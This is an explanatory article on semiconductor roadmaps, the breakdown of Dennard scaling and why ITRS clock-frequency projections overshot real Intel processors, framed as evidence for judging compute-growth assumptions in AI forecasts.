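# Semiconductor roadmaps, the end of Dennard scaling, and what they imply for assumptions about AI compute

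## What are Moore's law, Dennard scaling and a semiconductor roadmap?

A semiconductor roadmap is a document in which chipmakers, their suppliers and researchers jointly set out what computer chips will have to achieve in each future year, and which manufacturing problems nobody yet knows how to solve. The US industry produced its first national roadmap in 1992, covering the next 15 years. The series later became international and ran until 2016. Its contributors predicted the shrinking of transistors fairly well, but they badly misjudged processor speed. Speed had always risen steadily as transistors shrank, until it stalled in the mid-2000s when a rule known as Dennard scaling broke down. The contributors' record matters outside the chip industry because many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) also assume that computing power will keep getting cheaper at a steady rate.

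### Transistors, clock cycles and nodes

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire transistors together into circuits that add, compare or store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon carrying many transistors and the wires between them, all manufactured together. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Nvidia's P100 chip, on sale by 2016, had about 15 billion, according to the news report *Looking to the Future*.

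A processor works in step with a regular electrical pulse. Each beat is a clock cycle, in which every part of the processor completes one small piece of work. The clock frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions). The 80386 started at 16 megahertz and the Pentium at 66.

A technology node is a named generation of chip manufacturing. The name used to refer to a measurable dimension. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), from the industry's international roadmap group (ITRS), defined the node as the half-pitch of a DRAM chip, the standard kind of computer memory. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines on the chip. A new node meant reducing that distance to about 0.7 times its previous value. Since 0.7 squared is roughly a half, each transistor then took up about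 half the area, and about twice as many fitted in the same space. Node names are now largely labels that no longer match any measured dimension.

### Four trends that share a name

In its strict sense, "Moore's law" is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years since 1975. People also use the phrase to refer to the falling cost of each component, the rising clock frequency, and the growing amount of computing that a dollar buys. These four quantities need not change at the same rate. Between the 80386 and the Pentium, for instance, the number of transistors rose about elevenfold and the clock frequency about fourfold.

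The ITRS introduction lists components per chip, cost per function and microprocessor clock rate as separate trends, and attaches Moore's name only to the first. But even insiders used the name loosely. The same introduction gives the doubling time as 18 months, and *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002), a summary of the 2001 edition for computer engineers, also applies the name to the shrinking of features.

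Allan and colleagues report that cost per function fell by 25 to 30 percent a year, and they call this the engine of the industry's growth. They treat a processor's performance as its clock frequency multiplied by the number of instructions it completes per cycle, so a designer can improve performance with a better circuit layout as well as a faster clock. Performance per dollar, which matters most to someone buying computing power, depends on all of these factors and on the seller's price. Of these quantities, it is the furthest removed from what Moore measured.

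### Moore's two statements and Dennard's rule

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, and later co-founded Intel. He made his original forecast by drawing a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his argument on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so more chips are scrapped, and past a certain size the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth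 as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. He was less sure about the longer term but saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years.

Ten years later, Moore revised the rate. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959, roughly 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from one another. Chips could keep growing and lines could keep narrowing, but tighter packing could add at most another factor of four. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Simply extrapolating the total growth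 since 1959 would have missed this slowdown, because the total didn't show that one of its causes was running out.

Neither forecast was about clock frequency, although the 1965 article mentions in passing that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. The full rule came from IBM, where Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* that if a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink together, it gets faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant.

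For about three decades, Dennard scaling tied these trends together, so a new node brought more, cheaper and faster transistors without making the chip hotter. Gargini (2023) recalls in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that the industry summarized this as "Smaller, Faster, Cheaper". While it held, calling the whole combination Moore's law made little practical difference.

### From a national workshop to an international roadmap

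The roadmaps began as a response to Japanese competition. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92 percent of the DRAM chips sold in the United States, according to Gargini, who worked at Intel at the time. In 1987 the US government and 14 American chip companies founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, which ran planning workshops over the following year. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), by two SEMATECH staff members, describes a workshop that a federal advisory committee held in 1991 on whether American firms could reach a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation early. People in the industry generally thought they could, but it was less clear whether doing so would be profitable. The committee was due to close in 1992, and it asked the US trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to take over the work. Gordon Moore chaired the association's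 technology committee at the time.

In November 1992, about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, and mapped out five generations of chips up to 2007. They worked in 11 groups, on subjects such as lithography (printing patterns onto silicon) and packaging. Garcia (1997) points out in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* that this was an unusually long view for an industry whose products typically lasted three years. Garcia interviewed people involved and found three kinds of planning: extrapolating current trends, pushing existing techniques to their reasonable limits, and developing new technologies to go beyond those limits. Kyu suspects that the planners chose 15 years because that was long enough to need technologies that nobody knew how to make at the start.

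The association published a second edition, the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, in 1994. Its central assumption was that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts disputed this, but the participants could not agree on a slower rate, so they kept the old one. A third edition followed in 1997.

By then chipmaking had spread across several continents. In April 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and that year the five associations issued revised tables, the first product of the ITRS. A full edition came out in 1999 and every second year after that, with a smaller update in between. The last edition, ITRS 2.0, was dated 2015 and appeared in 2016.

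Its successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), run by the IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. HPCwire's *IEEE Releases Expansive 2018 Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2019) attributes the change to the decline of Moore's law, which had made other influences on computer performance more important. The new roadmap therefore covers whole systems as well as the devices inside them. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* page lists a series running from white papers in 2016 and a first full edition in 2017 to an update in 2025. A team called More Moore still sets out requirements for logic and memory chips 15 years ahead, as described in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024).

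### How the 2001 edition came together

The 2001 edition drew on 839 volunteer experts: 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. More than half worked for chipmakers. Most of the others came from equipment and materials suppliers, universities and research institutes. They belonged to twelve working groups, each responsible for a chapter. Eight groups covered the steps from designing a chip to packaging it, and four dealt with matters that affect every step, such as measurement and safety. Delegates from the regional groups met three times during 2001, in Grenoble, San Francisco and Santa Clara.

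A central committee, with two to four members from each region, first drafted overall tables of the main targets, including feature sizes, clock frequency, power and cost. The working groups then built more detailed tables from these. If a key row in the overall tables moved forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too by default. This kept the chapters consistent, but a mistaken number in the overall tables could spread through a whole edition. The ITRS committee said openly that it based the main targets partly on the commercial case for keeping up the historical pace, and that it wanted them to offset the working groups' tendency to grow conservative about their own fields. The numbers were therefore a mixture of forecasts and targets from the start.

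Each table had a column for every year from 2001 to 2007, the "near term", and then one column every three years up to 2016. Two of the main rows looked like this, with sizes in nanometres (billionths of a metre):

| Year of production | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 130 | 115 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
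| Processor gate length (finished transistor) | 65 | 53 | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

"Year of production" meant the year in which the first manufacturer shipped more than 10,000 chips a month made with production equipment, provided that a second company started production within three months. The tables therefore describe the leading edge, while most of the world's factories at any given time were making older chips with larger features.

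The cells also had colours. White meant manufacturable solutions were known and engineers were already optimising them. Yellow meant solutions were known, and red meant they were not. People in the industry called the red cells "red bricks" and a line of them across a table a "red brick wall". The 1999 edition warned that such a wall might block further scaling by 2005. Two years later the ITRS brought the possible date forward to 2003.

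Red covered two kinds of value, which the colour alone did not distinguish. The experts expected some to be reached, perhaps late, though they had little confidence in any solution then available. They expected others never to be reached, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. The ITRS introduction also notes a tendency to treat every number as certain, whatever its colour, and calls this "a serious mistake".

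### Why AI forecasters need a compute assumption

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialised chips, and using a finished model requires further calculations. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. How much computation a developer can afford depends on the budget and on price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys. Someone who wants to project what AI will be able to do in ten years, or what it will cost to run, therefore has to assume how price-performance will change or how much computation will be available in total. In many forecasts, this compute assumption is a single growth rate.

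Small differences in how fast price-performance improves lead to large differences over a decade. If price-performance doubles every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. If it doubles every three years, a dollar buys about 10 times as much, and if it doubles every four years, less than 6 times as much. Any of these rates could look reasonable on a chart of past prices.

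Semiconductor roadmaps are the closest thing we have to a long, documented test of this kind of projection. Hundreds of specialists, many of whom were building the chips in question, made the roadmaps and revised their numbers every year or two. They still got one major trend about right and another badly wrong. Their record is therefore evidence about how far to trust an AI forecast or scenario that assumes steady growth in computing power per dollar.

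## Why did smaller transistors stop delivering higher speed at the same power?

Clock frequencies stalled in the mid-2000s because of heat, even though transistors were still shrinking and getting faster. Engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage much from one node to the next, so each new node used more power per unit area. Chips were already hot by then because designers had spent some fifteen years raising clock frequencies faster than transistors sped up.

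### The 1974 rule, step by step

In 1970 IBM wanted memory chips that could replace a type of fast magnetic disk, at about a thousandth of main memory's cost per bit at the time. That required transistors about five times smaller than existing ones. Critchlow managed the group working on this, which included Dennard. *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999) describes how the group decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. They wanted to keep the electric field inside it constant so that the smaller version would be no less reliable.

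The field is the voltage divided by the distance over which it acts. Dividing both by the same factor, κ (kappa), leaves the field unchanged, and electrons then move through the silicon at the same speed as before. Dennard and colleagues worked out the consequences:

1. **Area.** The transistor's length, its width and the thickness of the insulator under its gate all fall to 1/κ. Its area falls to 1/κ², so κ² times as many fit in the same space.
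2. **Current.** The current per unit of width stays the same. The width is 1/κ of what it was, so the current is too.
3. **Capacitance.** This is the charge a circuit stores per volt. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to (1/κ²) ÷ (1/κ) = 1/κ.
4. **Delay.** To switch, a circuit has to move a charge equal to capacitance times voltage, which is now 1/κ² of its old value. The current that moves it is 1/κ, so switching takes 1/κ of the time and the clock can run κ times as fast.
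5. **Switching energy.** This is proportional to capacitance times the square of the supply voltage, so it falls to 1/κ × 1/κ² = 1/κ³.
6. **Power density.** Each circuit uses 1/κ³ of the energy per switch but switches κ times as often, so its power falls to 1/κ². Its area has also fallen to 1/κ², and power per unit of chip area stays constant.

The rule also requires κ times the concentration of the impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties. To test the rule, the IBM team compared a standard transistor, with a channel about 5 micrometres long, against one scaled down fivefold. Once they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily in the smaller device, because of the extra impurities.

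Shrinking did not speed up wires as it did transistors. A wire κ times smaller in length, width and thickness has κ times the resistance but 1/κ of the capacitance, so signals take as long as before to cross it. The 1974 paper treats this delay as a minor problem that would grow at micrometre dimensions. Chipmakers later eased it with thicker wires, extra wiring layers and copper.

### One generation, with and without a lower voltage

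κ has typically been about 1.4 for each new node, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a committee of American computing experts. The table shows the results of applying the rule to one such generation, and of the same calculation with the voltage unchanged.

| Quantity, relative to the previous node | Dennard's rule | κ = 1.4, voltage scaled | κ = 1.4, voltage fixed, full speed | κ = 1.4, voltage fixed, old clock |
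|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Supply voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | κ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Switching energy | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Power density | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If voltage is reduced along with transistor size, the chip has twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power. With the voltage fixed, switching energy falls only to 0.71 of its previous value, because only capacitance still shrinks. Power density then doubles if the chip runs at its full new speed, and rises by a factor of 1.4 even if the clock speed stays the same.

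A designer who can't remove any more heat has to choose between more circuits and a higher clock frequency. The designer can keep the old number of circuits, on half the area, and run them 1.4 times as fast, or use twice as many and run them at 0.7 times the old frequency. Either way, the chip does about 1.4 times as much work per second, instead of the 2.8 times that Dennard scaling would have given.

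The fixed-voltage columns assume that transistors still speed up by κ. In the idealised theory Critchlow gives, speed rises by κ² and power density by κ³, because a stronger field drives more current. Real transistors speed up much less than that, partly because electrons in silicon approach a maximum speed. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) assume a gain of κ for this reason. They too find that power density grows as κ², which they call "a severe cooling challenge".

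### Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly

From the mid-1970s, most chips ran at 5 volts to match the standard logic chips of the day. For about fifteen years, chipmakers shrank their transistors without lowering the voltage. Engineers began seriously considering 3.3 volts in the mid-1980s. Critchlow remembers strong resistance from systems and marketing people because the industry had invested so much in 5-volt parts.

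They could wait because they had moved to CMOS, a newer style of circuit that draws significant power only while it is switching. Earlier designs drew power all the time. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the move to CMOS cut a processor's power about tenfold, a saving the industry could make only once.

Voltages fell in the 1990s, but how closely they followed the rule depends on how one fits the data. Horowitz and colleagues describe a nearly proportional decline, starting from 5 volts at the 0.5-micrometre node. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), which covers 790 processors, found that voltage fell roughly with the square root of feature size between the 0.6- and 0.13-micrometre nodes. That larger dataset deserves more weight, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar report the same trend from IBM's archives. A square-root decline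 multiplies voltage by about 0.84 per generation instead of 0.71, which alone would raise power density 1.4 times per generation at full speed.

Higher voltages made circuits faster and less sensitive to electrical noise and manufacturing variation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar add that lowering the voltage gradually avoided a rapid growth in leakage.

### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. If engineers lower only the supply voltage, the transistor slows down. To maintain its speed, they have to lower the threshold too, which makes the transistor harder to turn off.

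The gate works by raising or lowering an energy barrier that electrons have to cross. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few have enough to get over even a high barrier. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises but never reaches zero. The resulting current below the threshold is approximately

I = I₀ × exp[q(Vg − Vt) / αkT]

where Vg is the gate voltage, Vt the threshold voltage, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. I₀ is about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width. The factor α, usually around 1.3, accounts for the fact that some of the gate voltage is lost before it reaches the barrier. In a transistor that is meant to be off, Vg is zero, and the formula gives the leakage current.

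Leakage depends on kT/q, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. This value depends only on temperature, so it doesn't fall as transistors shrink. Multiplying 26 by 1.3, and then by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), shows that leakage rises tenfold for every 78 millivolts taken off the threshold. Working chips are hotter, which increases leakage. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999), an analysis of Intel's processors, uses 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 millivolts at 100°C. The usual rule of thumb, a tenfold rise for each 100 millivolts, therefore applies to a hot chip.

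Thresholds were historically around 800 millivolts. By the rule of thumb, the leakage current at that level is a hundred-millionth of I₀. Halving the threshold to 400 millivolts multiplies leakage by 10,000, but only to a ten-thousandth of I₀. Engineers could therefore lower thresholds for many years while leakage grew exponentially without noticeably increasing a chip's total power.

Borkar projected how quickly leakage would grow, starting from the 0.25-micrometre node of the late 1990s, with a threshold voltage of 450 millivolts, and lowering the threshold by 15 percent per generation. The first cut is about 68 millivolts, enough to raise leakage nearly fivefold per micrometre of transistor width. Each new chip also had about 50 percent more total transistor width, so its leakage current would rise about 7.5-fold. Allowing for the lower supply voltage, leakage power would rise about fivefold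 per generation, while switching power would stay constant in theory. Over three generations, that is a 125-fold increase, enough to raise leakage power from 0.1 percent of switching power to more than 12 percent.

Voltage scaling slowed at about the 130-nanometre node, although Horowitz and colleagues put the slowdown one node earlier, at 180 nanometres, for the fastest processors. By the 90-nanometre node, supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage was a significant part of total power in high-performance chips.

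Dennard and colleagues had already found in 1974 measurements that the current below the threshold changed just as gradually in the small transistor as in the large one. They wrote that this behaviour "does not scale as desired", though their main concern was memory chips, which lose stored data when charge leaks away. According to a forum post, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi discussed the problem at length in a 1995 paper and expected it to stay manageable until 2004.

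Designers could still lower the voltage, however. To reach a given speed, they can use a low supply voltage with a low threshold voltage and accept more leakage, or raise both and spend more energy on switching. Horowitz and colleagues explain that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of switching power, so the heavy leakage of fast chips was deliberate. A design with leakage anywhere between 20 and 100 percent of switching power uses less than 10 percent more energy than the optimum.

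Once a chip is at that optimum, the best threshold voltage no longer falls when engineers lower the supply voltage. In their model of a 90-nanometre circuit, the best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply but 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. Because the supply falls while the threshold rises, the gap between them shrinks and the circuit slows sharply. Engineers could still build chips that ran at lower voltages, but not without losing speed.

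### Leakage through the gate insulator

Current also began to leak through the thin insulating layer between the gate and the silicon. Dennard scaling requires this layer to shrink along with the rest of the transistor. When Dennard presented the early results in 1972, people in the audience laughed at his mention of an insulator 20 nanometres thick, because many thought the practical limit was near 100 nanometres. By the late 1990s chipmakers were developing transistors with insulators of about 4 nanometres, and in a 2006 paper Dennard, Cai and Kumar modelled one of 1.15 nanometres, only a few atoms thick.

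At that thickness, electrons can tunnel through the insulator, a quantum effect that lets them cross a barrier without the energy to climb over it. Raising the threshold voltage does not stop this, because the current flows through the insulator and not along the channel between the transistor's other two terminals. A thicker layer of the same material would reduce the tunneling, but it would also weaken the gate's control over the channel.

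Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote in 2006 that thinning of the gate insulator had come to an end unless a "high-κ" material succeeded. (This κ measures how strongly an insulator transmits an electric field and is unrelated to the scaling factor.) A high-κ layer can be physically thicker than a layer of traditional silicon dioxide and still give the gate as much control. Intel introduced a hafnium-based gate insulator of this kind in its 45-nanometre chips a year later.

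Clock frequencies did not start rising again with the new insulator, which suggests that the insulator was not the main constraint. Horowitz and colleagues had already judged in 2005 that leakage over the barrier was the larger part of total leakage in most devices. That leakage depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, which a new insulator does not change.

### Designers shortened the clock cycle

In the 1990s, clock frequencies rose faster than Dennard scaling provided for, so even perfect scaling would not have kept chips cool. Borkar found that the frequency of Intel's processors doubled with each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised it by only about 43 percent.

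The rest of the increase in clock speed came from doing less in each cycle. Engineers measure the length of a cycle in inverter delays. An inverter is the simplest logic circuit, turning a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and the standard delay is the time one inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. Since this delay shrinks along with the transistor, Dennard scaling alone would leave the number of delays per cycle constant. The National Research Council reports that the number fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004.

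Designers achieved this mainly through pipelining, which divides the processing of an instruction into stages, like an assembly line. Using more, shorter stages reduces the work done in each cycle, so the clock can run faster. Intel's 80386 had two stages, and the 2004 Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that if clock frequencies had only kept pace with transistor speed, the processors of 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz instead of several gigahertz.

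Designers raised clock frequencies partly because the alternative, using extra transistors to complete more instructions per cycle, gave poor returns. Pollack (1999), a talk by the head of Intel's processor research titled *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, compared successive Intel designs and found that each new one took two to three times the area of its predecessor, in the same manufacturing technology, for 1.5 to 1.7 times the performance. This became known as Pollack's rule: performance grows roughly with the square root of a design's complexity. The larger sample in *CPU DB* broadly supports the rule. Performance in that sample rose with area to the power 0.46, so doubling the area brought a gain of about 38 percent. Chipmakers could also compete on clock frequency, which gave designers another reason to raise it.

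Power rose accordingly. Pollack estimated that voltage was falling to about 0.8 of its previous value each generation, rather than 0.7. If a design moves to the next node at that voltage and its frequency doubles, its power falls only to 0.7 × 0.8² × 2, or about 0.9 of its previous value. Its area has halved, so power density rises by about 80 percent, the top of Pollack's range. Danowitz and colleagues measured a cumulative rise of more than 32 times between the 80386 and 2005. Without energy-saving techniques such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, the rise would have been about 200 times.

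The faster designs also used more energy per instruction. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's 486 of 1989 but used 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction.

This could not continue for long. Borkar noted in 1999 that chips had passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate, and calculated that if the trends persisted, a processor would dissipate about 2,000 watts by 2010, or 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Processors instead levelled off at around 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling. Even getting close to that limit took a massive heat sink and a dedicated fan.

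Shortening the clock cycle could only help up to a point, because each cycle has to contain some useful logic. By 2004, shortening it further brought little extra performance while still adding power and design cost. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (Naffziger, 2006), a talk by an engineer at Intel's rival AMD, shows pipelines growing until Prescott and then shrinking in Intel's Core 2 of 2006. Chipmakers started putting several slower processors on one chip instead. Danowitz and colleagues confirm that transistors kept getting faster after 2000, but designers now used that speed to do more work in each cycle.

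Anyone who extrapolated clock frequency in 2000 was therefore assuming both faster transistors and fewer gate delays per clock cycle. Transistors could still get faster, but the reduction in gate delays per cycle, which had contributed almost as much in each generation, was nearly over. In 1975, Moore had similarly separated the growth in components per chip into its causes and seen that one of them was running out.

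### What was physics and what was economics

No change of design can remove the thermal spread of electron energies. Even a perfect gate, with α equal to 1, would need 60 millivolts at room temperature to change the leakage tenfold. The limit applies to any device that controls current with an energy barrier, including transistors made from nanotubes or graphene. The National Research Council cites a study of exotic materials in which the best improved on silicon by only about a factor of two at the same power. Devices that work on other principles, such as deliberate tunnelling or tiny mechanical relays, could in theory switch at lower voltages, but in 2011 the Council's committee did not expect any of them to change the situation within a decade.

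Temperature is the only term in kT/q that engineers can change. The 1974 paper considers dividing it by κ along with the voltage, but notes that this would upset other parts of the scaling. It would also soon become impractical, because a single step of 1.4 takes a chip from room temperature to about −59°C, and the next step would have to go even lower. For an office or home computer, refrigeration usually costs far more than the improvement is worth.

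The air-cooling limit is more economic than the phrase "physical limit" suggests. Air can carry only so much heat away from a small surface, but liquid can carry more, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar mention cutting channels for it into the back of the chip. The limit is also not exactly 130 watts. Naffziger's talk includes a comparison with dual-core packages that drew 173 watts each. The National Research Council, in its history of computer performance, explains the stall by saying that further increases in power had become "questionable from an economic perspective". Customers were unwilling to pay for the power supplies and cooling that a faster clock would have needed.

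Commercial choices also affected the timing. Physics made it certain that Dennard scaling would end, but the stall came in the mid-2000s because of how the industry had used its thermal headroom. Keeping 5 volts for so long and shortening the clock cycle used up headroom that perfect Dennard scaling would have preserved. As a rough estimate, if power density had still been at its mid-1980s level when voltages stopped falling, and had then doubled with each generation, it would have taken about five generations, or roughly a decade, to rise 32-fold. But processors would have been much slower in the meantime, and any company that held back would have lost sales to one that didn't.

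## What did the roadmaps say about clock speed, and when did they change it?

The ITRS editions of 2001, 2003 and 2005 all projected that processors would run at more than 11 GHz by 2010. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2010 ran at 3.6 GHz. The 2003 edition raised the projections, and the 2005 edition repeated them after real clock frequencies had stalled. The 2007 edition halved the projected frequency for 2007 and cut the projected growth rate by slightly more than half.

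### The projections beside real processors

The table sets five editions beside the clock frequencies of real Intel desktop processors, all in gigahertz.

| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 edition | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2001 edition | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 | – | – |
| 2003 edition | – | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 53.2 | – |
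| 2005 edition | – | – | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 53.2 | 73.1 |
| 2007 edition | – | – | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Intel desktop chips | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The 1999 figures come from a news report on Design & Reuse, a website for chip designers. The 2001 and 2003 rows come from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* for those years, and the 2005 row comes from the executive summary of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005). Sebastian Nickel compared the later editions in the forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* and quotes the 2007 edition's starting point of 4.7 GHz and growth rate of about 8 percent a year. The rest of the 2007 row is calculated from those two figures.

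The last row gives the rated clock frequency of the Pentium 4 up to 2005, a Core 2 Extreme in 2007, and Intel Core i5, i7 and i9 chips after that. Since about 2008, such chips have been able to run faster than their rated frequency in short bursts, reaching 4.2 GHz in 2016 and 5.3 GHz in 2020.

Compared with these chips, the 2001 edition's forecasts were too high by a factor of 3.2 for 2010 and 7.2 for 2016. The 2003 and 2005 editions were both too high by a factor of 4.2 for 2010 and 9.9 for 2016. The 2007 edition was much closer, too high by factors of 1.6 and 2.3, but it was forecasting over a shorter period.

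The errors are smaller if the projections are compared with IBM's mainframe processors, which ran at 5.2 GHz in 2010 and 5.0 GHz in 2016, with far more expensive cooling than a desktop computer has. The 2001 edition was then too high by a factor of 2.2 for 2010 and 5.8 for 2016, and the next two editions by factors of 2.9 and 7.9. No commercial processor came close to the projections for 2016.

The roadmap's "on-chip local clock" row can fairly be compared with the advertised frequencies of processors. That label could mean something faster, since the contributors distinguished local signals from those that have to cross the whole chip. But the early columns match ordinary processors well, at 1.7 GHz for 2001 and 3.0 GHz for 2003, and the contributors explained that microprocessors set the row's values.

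### What the 2001 contributors foresaw

The reasoning behind the 2001 figures is in a separate chapter, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001). Like Borkar, the contributors traced the doubling of clock frequency in each generation about equally to faster transistors and to fewer inverter delays per cycle. They expected the second source to run out, for three reasons:

- A circuit cannot generate a clean clock pulse if the cycle is shorter than about 6 to 8 inverter delays.
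- Each pipeline stage needs a circuit to hold its result for the next stage, and this takes 2 to 3 delays however little work the stage does. In a cycle of 16 delays, that is already 13 to 19 percent of the time.
- Some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest memory, made 14 to 16 delays a practical minimum.

They therefore assumed that the cycle would shrink to 16 delays at the 90-nanometre node and stay there. After that, the clock would speed up only as fast as transistors did. As a result, the projected clock speed in the table rises by 32 percent a year from 2001 to 2005, and by about 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. If the contributors had doubled the frequency at each of the five nodes up to 2016, they would have projected 54 GHz instead of 28.8 GHz.

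So they correctly saw that one of the two sources of growth was ending, and they cut their long-run growth rate. Their projection for 2016 was still about seven times too high, mainly because they assumed that the other source would continue. The projection was already 1.4 times too high by 2005. The remaining factor of 5.3 built up between 2005 and 2016, when the projected clock speed rose more than fivefold and the actual speed hardly changed. Transistors did get faster in those years, but power limits kept designers from using the extra speed to run the clock faster.

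The contributors knew about the power problem. In the same chapter, they noted that supply voltage had been falling by only 15% per generation while frequency doubled, and concluded that packages could not keep supporting this trend. If designers continued with existing techniques, processors would exceed package power limits more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap period. The alternative was to put less logic on the chip or leave more of it idle.

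The roadmaps also described the solution the industry later adopted. Two processor cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage can in principle do the same work as one core at full speed. Switching power is proportional to voltage squared times frequency, so the pair uses 2 × ¼ × ½, or a quarter, of the power. The ITRS model of a future processor already had several cores, with the number doubling at each node.

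The 2001 edition also lists growing leakage through the gate insulator among the reasons total power would keep rising. It adds that some working groups had treated the past trend in clock frequency as a requirement for future transistors, which then had to be so fast that they leaked heavily. By 2003, the roadmap described power as one of the "grand challenges" of recent editions.

These warnings did not lower the roadmap's clock projections. They appeared pages away from the tables, which still showed frequency rising smoothly to 28.8 GHz.

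Similar warnings had come from inside Intel. In the 1999 talk that gave rise to Pollack's rule, Pollack plotted the power density of successive Intel processors on a logarithmic chart. The trend line passed the power density of the hot plate in Borkar's comparison and rose towards those of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. The chart showed that the trend could not continue, but not whether chipmakers would find new ways to save power or give up on faster clocks. The 2001 ITRS chapter cites Pollack's rule.

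### The figures went up in 2003

Others in the industry were more optimistic than the roadmap, whose 2001 edition projected 11.5 GHz. In 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, forecast processors running at 30 GHz by 2010. Intel's fastest chip at the start of 2002 ran at 2.2 GHz, so his forecast required clock speed to double about every two years, as it had in the 1990s.

The next edition moved towards the optimists, raising its clock speed forecast by 31 percent for 2010 and 38 percent for 2016. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) says the forecast rose because contributors now thought designers could shorten the clock cycle from 16 inverter delays to 12. If nothing else changes, this makes the clock a third faster.

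Both editions assumed almost exactly the same transistor speed in 2010. A clock of 11.5 GHz has a cycle of 87 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and dividing by 16 inverter delays gives 5.4 picoseconds for each. A clock of 15.1 GHz has a cycle of 66 picoseconds, and dividing by 12 gives 5.5. The increase in clock speed therefore came entirely from the new assumption that designers would use 12 inverter delays per cycle instead of 16.

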